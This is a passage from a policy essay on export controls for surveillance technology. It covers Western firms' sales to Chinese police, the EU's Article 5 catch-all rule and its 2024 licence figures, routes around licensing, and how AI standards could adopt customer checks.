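Dell, Cisco, Intel, Thermo Fisher and Amazon Web Services said they follow export control policies. In 2019 Dell's official account on the Chinese social network WeChat had promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition", and until August 2025 Thermo Fisher's website marketed DNA kits to Chinese police as suited to minorities such as Uyghurs. Microsoft said it found no evidence that it had "knowingly sold technology to the military or police" for upgrades to the Golden Shield, China's national policing system. Nvidia said it does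 not work with police in China. Intel, quoted in The Denver Gazette, promised to "act swiftly" if it learned of credible misuse by a former partner, a Chinese fingerprint company.

The companies may well have obeyed the law. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States banned exports of policing equipment to China, but the ban does not account for newer technology or general products such as databases and servers. Four lawyers told the AP that some of the sales could have gone against at least the spirit of the rules. Raj Bhala, a professor of trade law, called it "the kind of gray area that we put in exams". If all the sales were legal, the problem is the law, which let companies equip a police state with ordinary products.

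The authorities in Xinjiang told the AP that they do not target any ethnicity and that Western countries use such technology too.

### Europe's rule on cyber-surveillance

Under the European Union's (2021) regulation on dual-use items, national authorities should consider the risk that a buyer will use cyber-surveillance items for "internal repression". Article 5 adds a catch-all control for unlisted cyber-surveillance items.

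An authority can require a licence by telling the exporter that the items may be intended for repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter's own checks make it aware that the items are intended for such use, it must tell the authority, which decides whether the export needs a licence.

*Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), published by both the Council of the European Union and the European Commission, explains that an exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A mere possibility is not enough, but the exporter must take steps to find out, so it can't stay ignorant on purpose. This is still a higher bar than the American committee's "significant risk", so a salesman who suspects that an interior ministry intends misuse, but has seen nothing in writing, could probably stay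 silent.

The rule is hard to apply to face recognition. The regulation covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, and under the guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design. This definition excludes cameras that film people in public places. It could include software that analyses stored video, or a whole system that combines cameras with AI, but the exporter has to examine each case.

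SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, doubts that software fed by visible street cameras could count as covert. The guidelines may still cover some of it, since they treat surveillance as covert when people cannot expect it, or when someone diverts the footage to another purpose without their knowledge. If a foreign ministry secretly matched footage from traffic cameras to find marchers, an exporter could hardly deny that this was covert. The ministry would have a better claim to the software if it announced on television that it would identify everyone who marched, because nobody could then say they had not expected it.

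Article 5 seems to have done little so far, judging by the licence figures. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), companies in the EU made 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, for 71 destinations. Governments issued 293 licences and refused 13.

| Applications in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications interception systems | 233 |
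| Communication monitoring software | 46 |
| Intrusion software, which breaks into phones and computers | 18 |
| Everything else | 23 |
| Total | 320 |

The three named types are already on the EU's control list, so they would need a licence even without Article 5. If each application counts once, at most 23 applications were for the unlisted items that Article 5 was written to cover. Governments refused about 4% of the applications they decided, compared with about 6% in 2023.

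A low refusal rate does not prove that officials are lax, because companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, and many buyers will be police forces that need a judge's permission to tap a phone. The published totals don't show what each end user received. SIPRI also found that use of the catch-all control had been limited, probably because exporters did not understand it. It asked for worked examples, which businesses had requested but the guidelines left out. The Commission is now reviewing the whole regulation. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports a public consultation that ran until 15 October. Removing the word "covert" from the definition would bring in much more face recognition, but officials would also have to examine many harmless door-entry systems.

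### Sales that need no licence

A government that wants to repress its own people can often avoid export controls by buying at home. Foreign governments have no say when the Chinese company Hikvision sells cameras in Urumqi. American police can buy face recognition from Clearview without an export licence because the sale is domestic. If Hungarian police had ordered software from another EU country to identify people at Pride, the seller probably wouldn't have needed a licence either, because most transfers of dual-use items within the EU don't require one.

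A state that doesn't make the controlled goods itself usually gets them through resale. A dealer can order a thousand servers for a "data centre" and deliver them to the police. Under the EU guidelines, exporters should look at distributors as well as end users, but an exporter often sees only the dealer's paperwork. When the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue, 20 former US officials and security experts objected in a letter, arguing that the chips would reach the Chinese military and intelligence services whoever bought them. Nvidia replied that it had not designed the H20 for police surveillance.

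Software is harder to control than chips. In 2018 Landasoft opened accounts with Amazon Web Services and, through a self-service website, with Microsoft's Azure. Amazon said Landasoft used its services very little and for a short time, and Microsoft said it had deleted any data. American rules have generally not treated renting a remote computer as an export, so a company on an export-control list may be able to use a chip that it could not legally import.

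Export controls cover open-weight models even less, because US rules mostly exempt software that anyone may download. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published parameters, and the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A rule that covered open-weight models would have to prevent their publication, which would also keep them from hospitals and human rights groups. It would not affect Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

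Controls can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Dissidents need phones, encryption and translation software at least as much as the police do. American sanctions on Iran kept some of these from ordinary Iranians until the US government wrote exceptions. A listing that names particular police forces and companies avoids most of this harm.

### Foreign policy and human rights

The Entity List protects the foreign policy interests of the United States, which include human rights only when the government of the day thinks so. The Chinese government could therefore present the 2019 listing as an attack on its technology companies during a trade war, and some American officials probably welcomed it as one.

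But the United States has also listed companies from friendly countries. In November 2021 it added NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus spyware governments had used against journalists and activists. It would not, however, list an American police force.

Other governments can use the same method for their own purposes. In June 2026 Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reported that Chinese exporters could no longer supply dual-use items to ten American organisations, including drone makers and rare earth companies. A ministry spokesperson described this as a response to Washington adding Chinese firms to a list of companies linked to the Chinese military, and neither list had anything to do with repression.

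A licence requirement protects people abroad only as long as the licensing government is willing to lose the sale. The H20 agreement gives that government a share of the revenue, and therefore a reason to approve sales.

### Customer checks in AI standards

Private standards could still borrow from export control by requiring suppliers to check who their customers are, and to stop and investigate when they see a warning sign. Swaminathan and Danks proposed something similar for Clearview's clients. In 2020 the US State Department published voluntary guidance of this kind for companies that sell surveillance products to foreign governments. In 2023 the AI policy researchers Egan and Heim proposed that companies renting out the computing power for the most advanced AI should check their customers much as banks do, although they were more concerned with dangerous models than with repression.

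According to Biometric Update, rights groups asked the European Commission to say that the EU AI Act's bans also cover developing remote biometric identification for export.

These proposals would be easy to adapt for ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework, although none was written for either. The first column of the table paraphrases warning signs from the EU guidelines. The other two columns suggest how an AI standard could use them.

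| Warning sign | Example for an AI supplier | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The seller advertises the item for covert surveillance | A brochure promises to find "key persons" | Withdraw the claim and review past sales |
| Someone has misused a similar item for repression | Police used a rival's software to fine marchers | Get a signed statement of use before supplying |
| The end user has obvious ties to a government with a record of repression | The buyer is a contractor for an interior ministry | Require approval from outside the sales department |
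| The item could help build a system known to be misused | The tender asks for a connection to the IJOP | Refuse |

An auditor could check these requirements without deciding what "responsible" means. The auditor would only need to find out whether the tender mentioned the IJOP and whether the company refused or shipped. A company that accepted the risk and signed a form, which ISO/IEC 42001 now allows, would fail the audit.

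Companies help write the standards, and they would probably resist these requirements, which would take honest suppliers some time and lose them a few customers. A standard also provides no official to refuse a licence and no penalty for exporting without one. A supplier that breaks the rules can only be denied a certificate. Hikvision could go on selling cameras to the police, but it would either lose its certificate or have to lie to the auditor.
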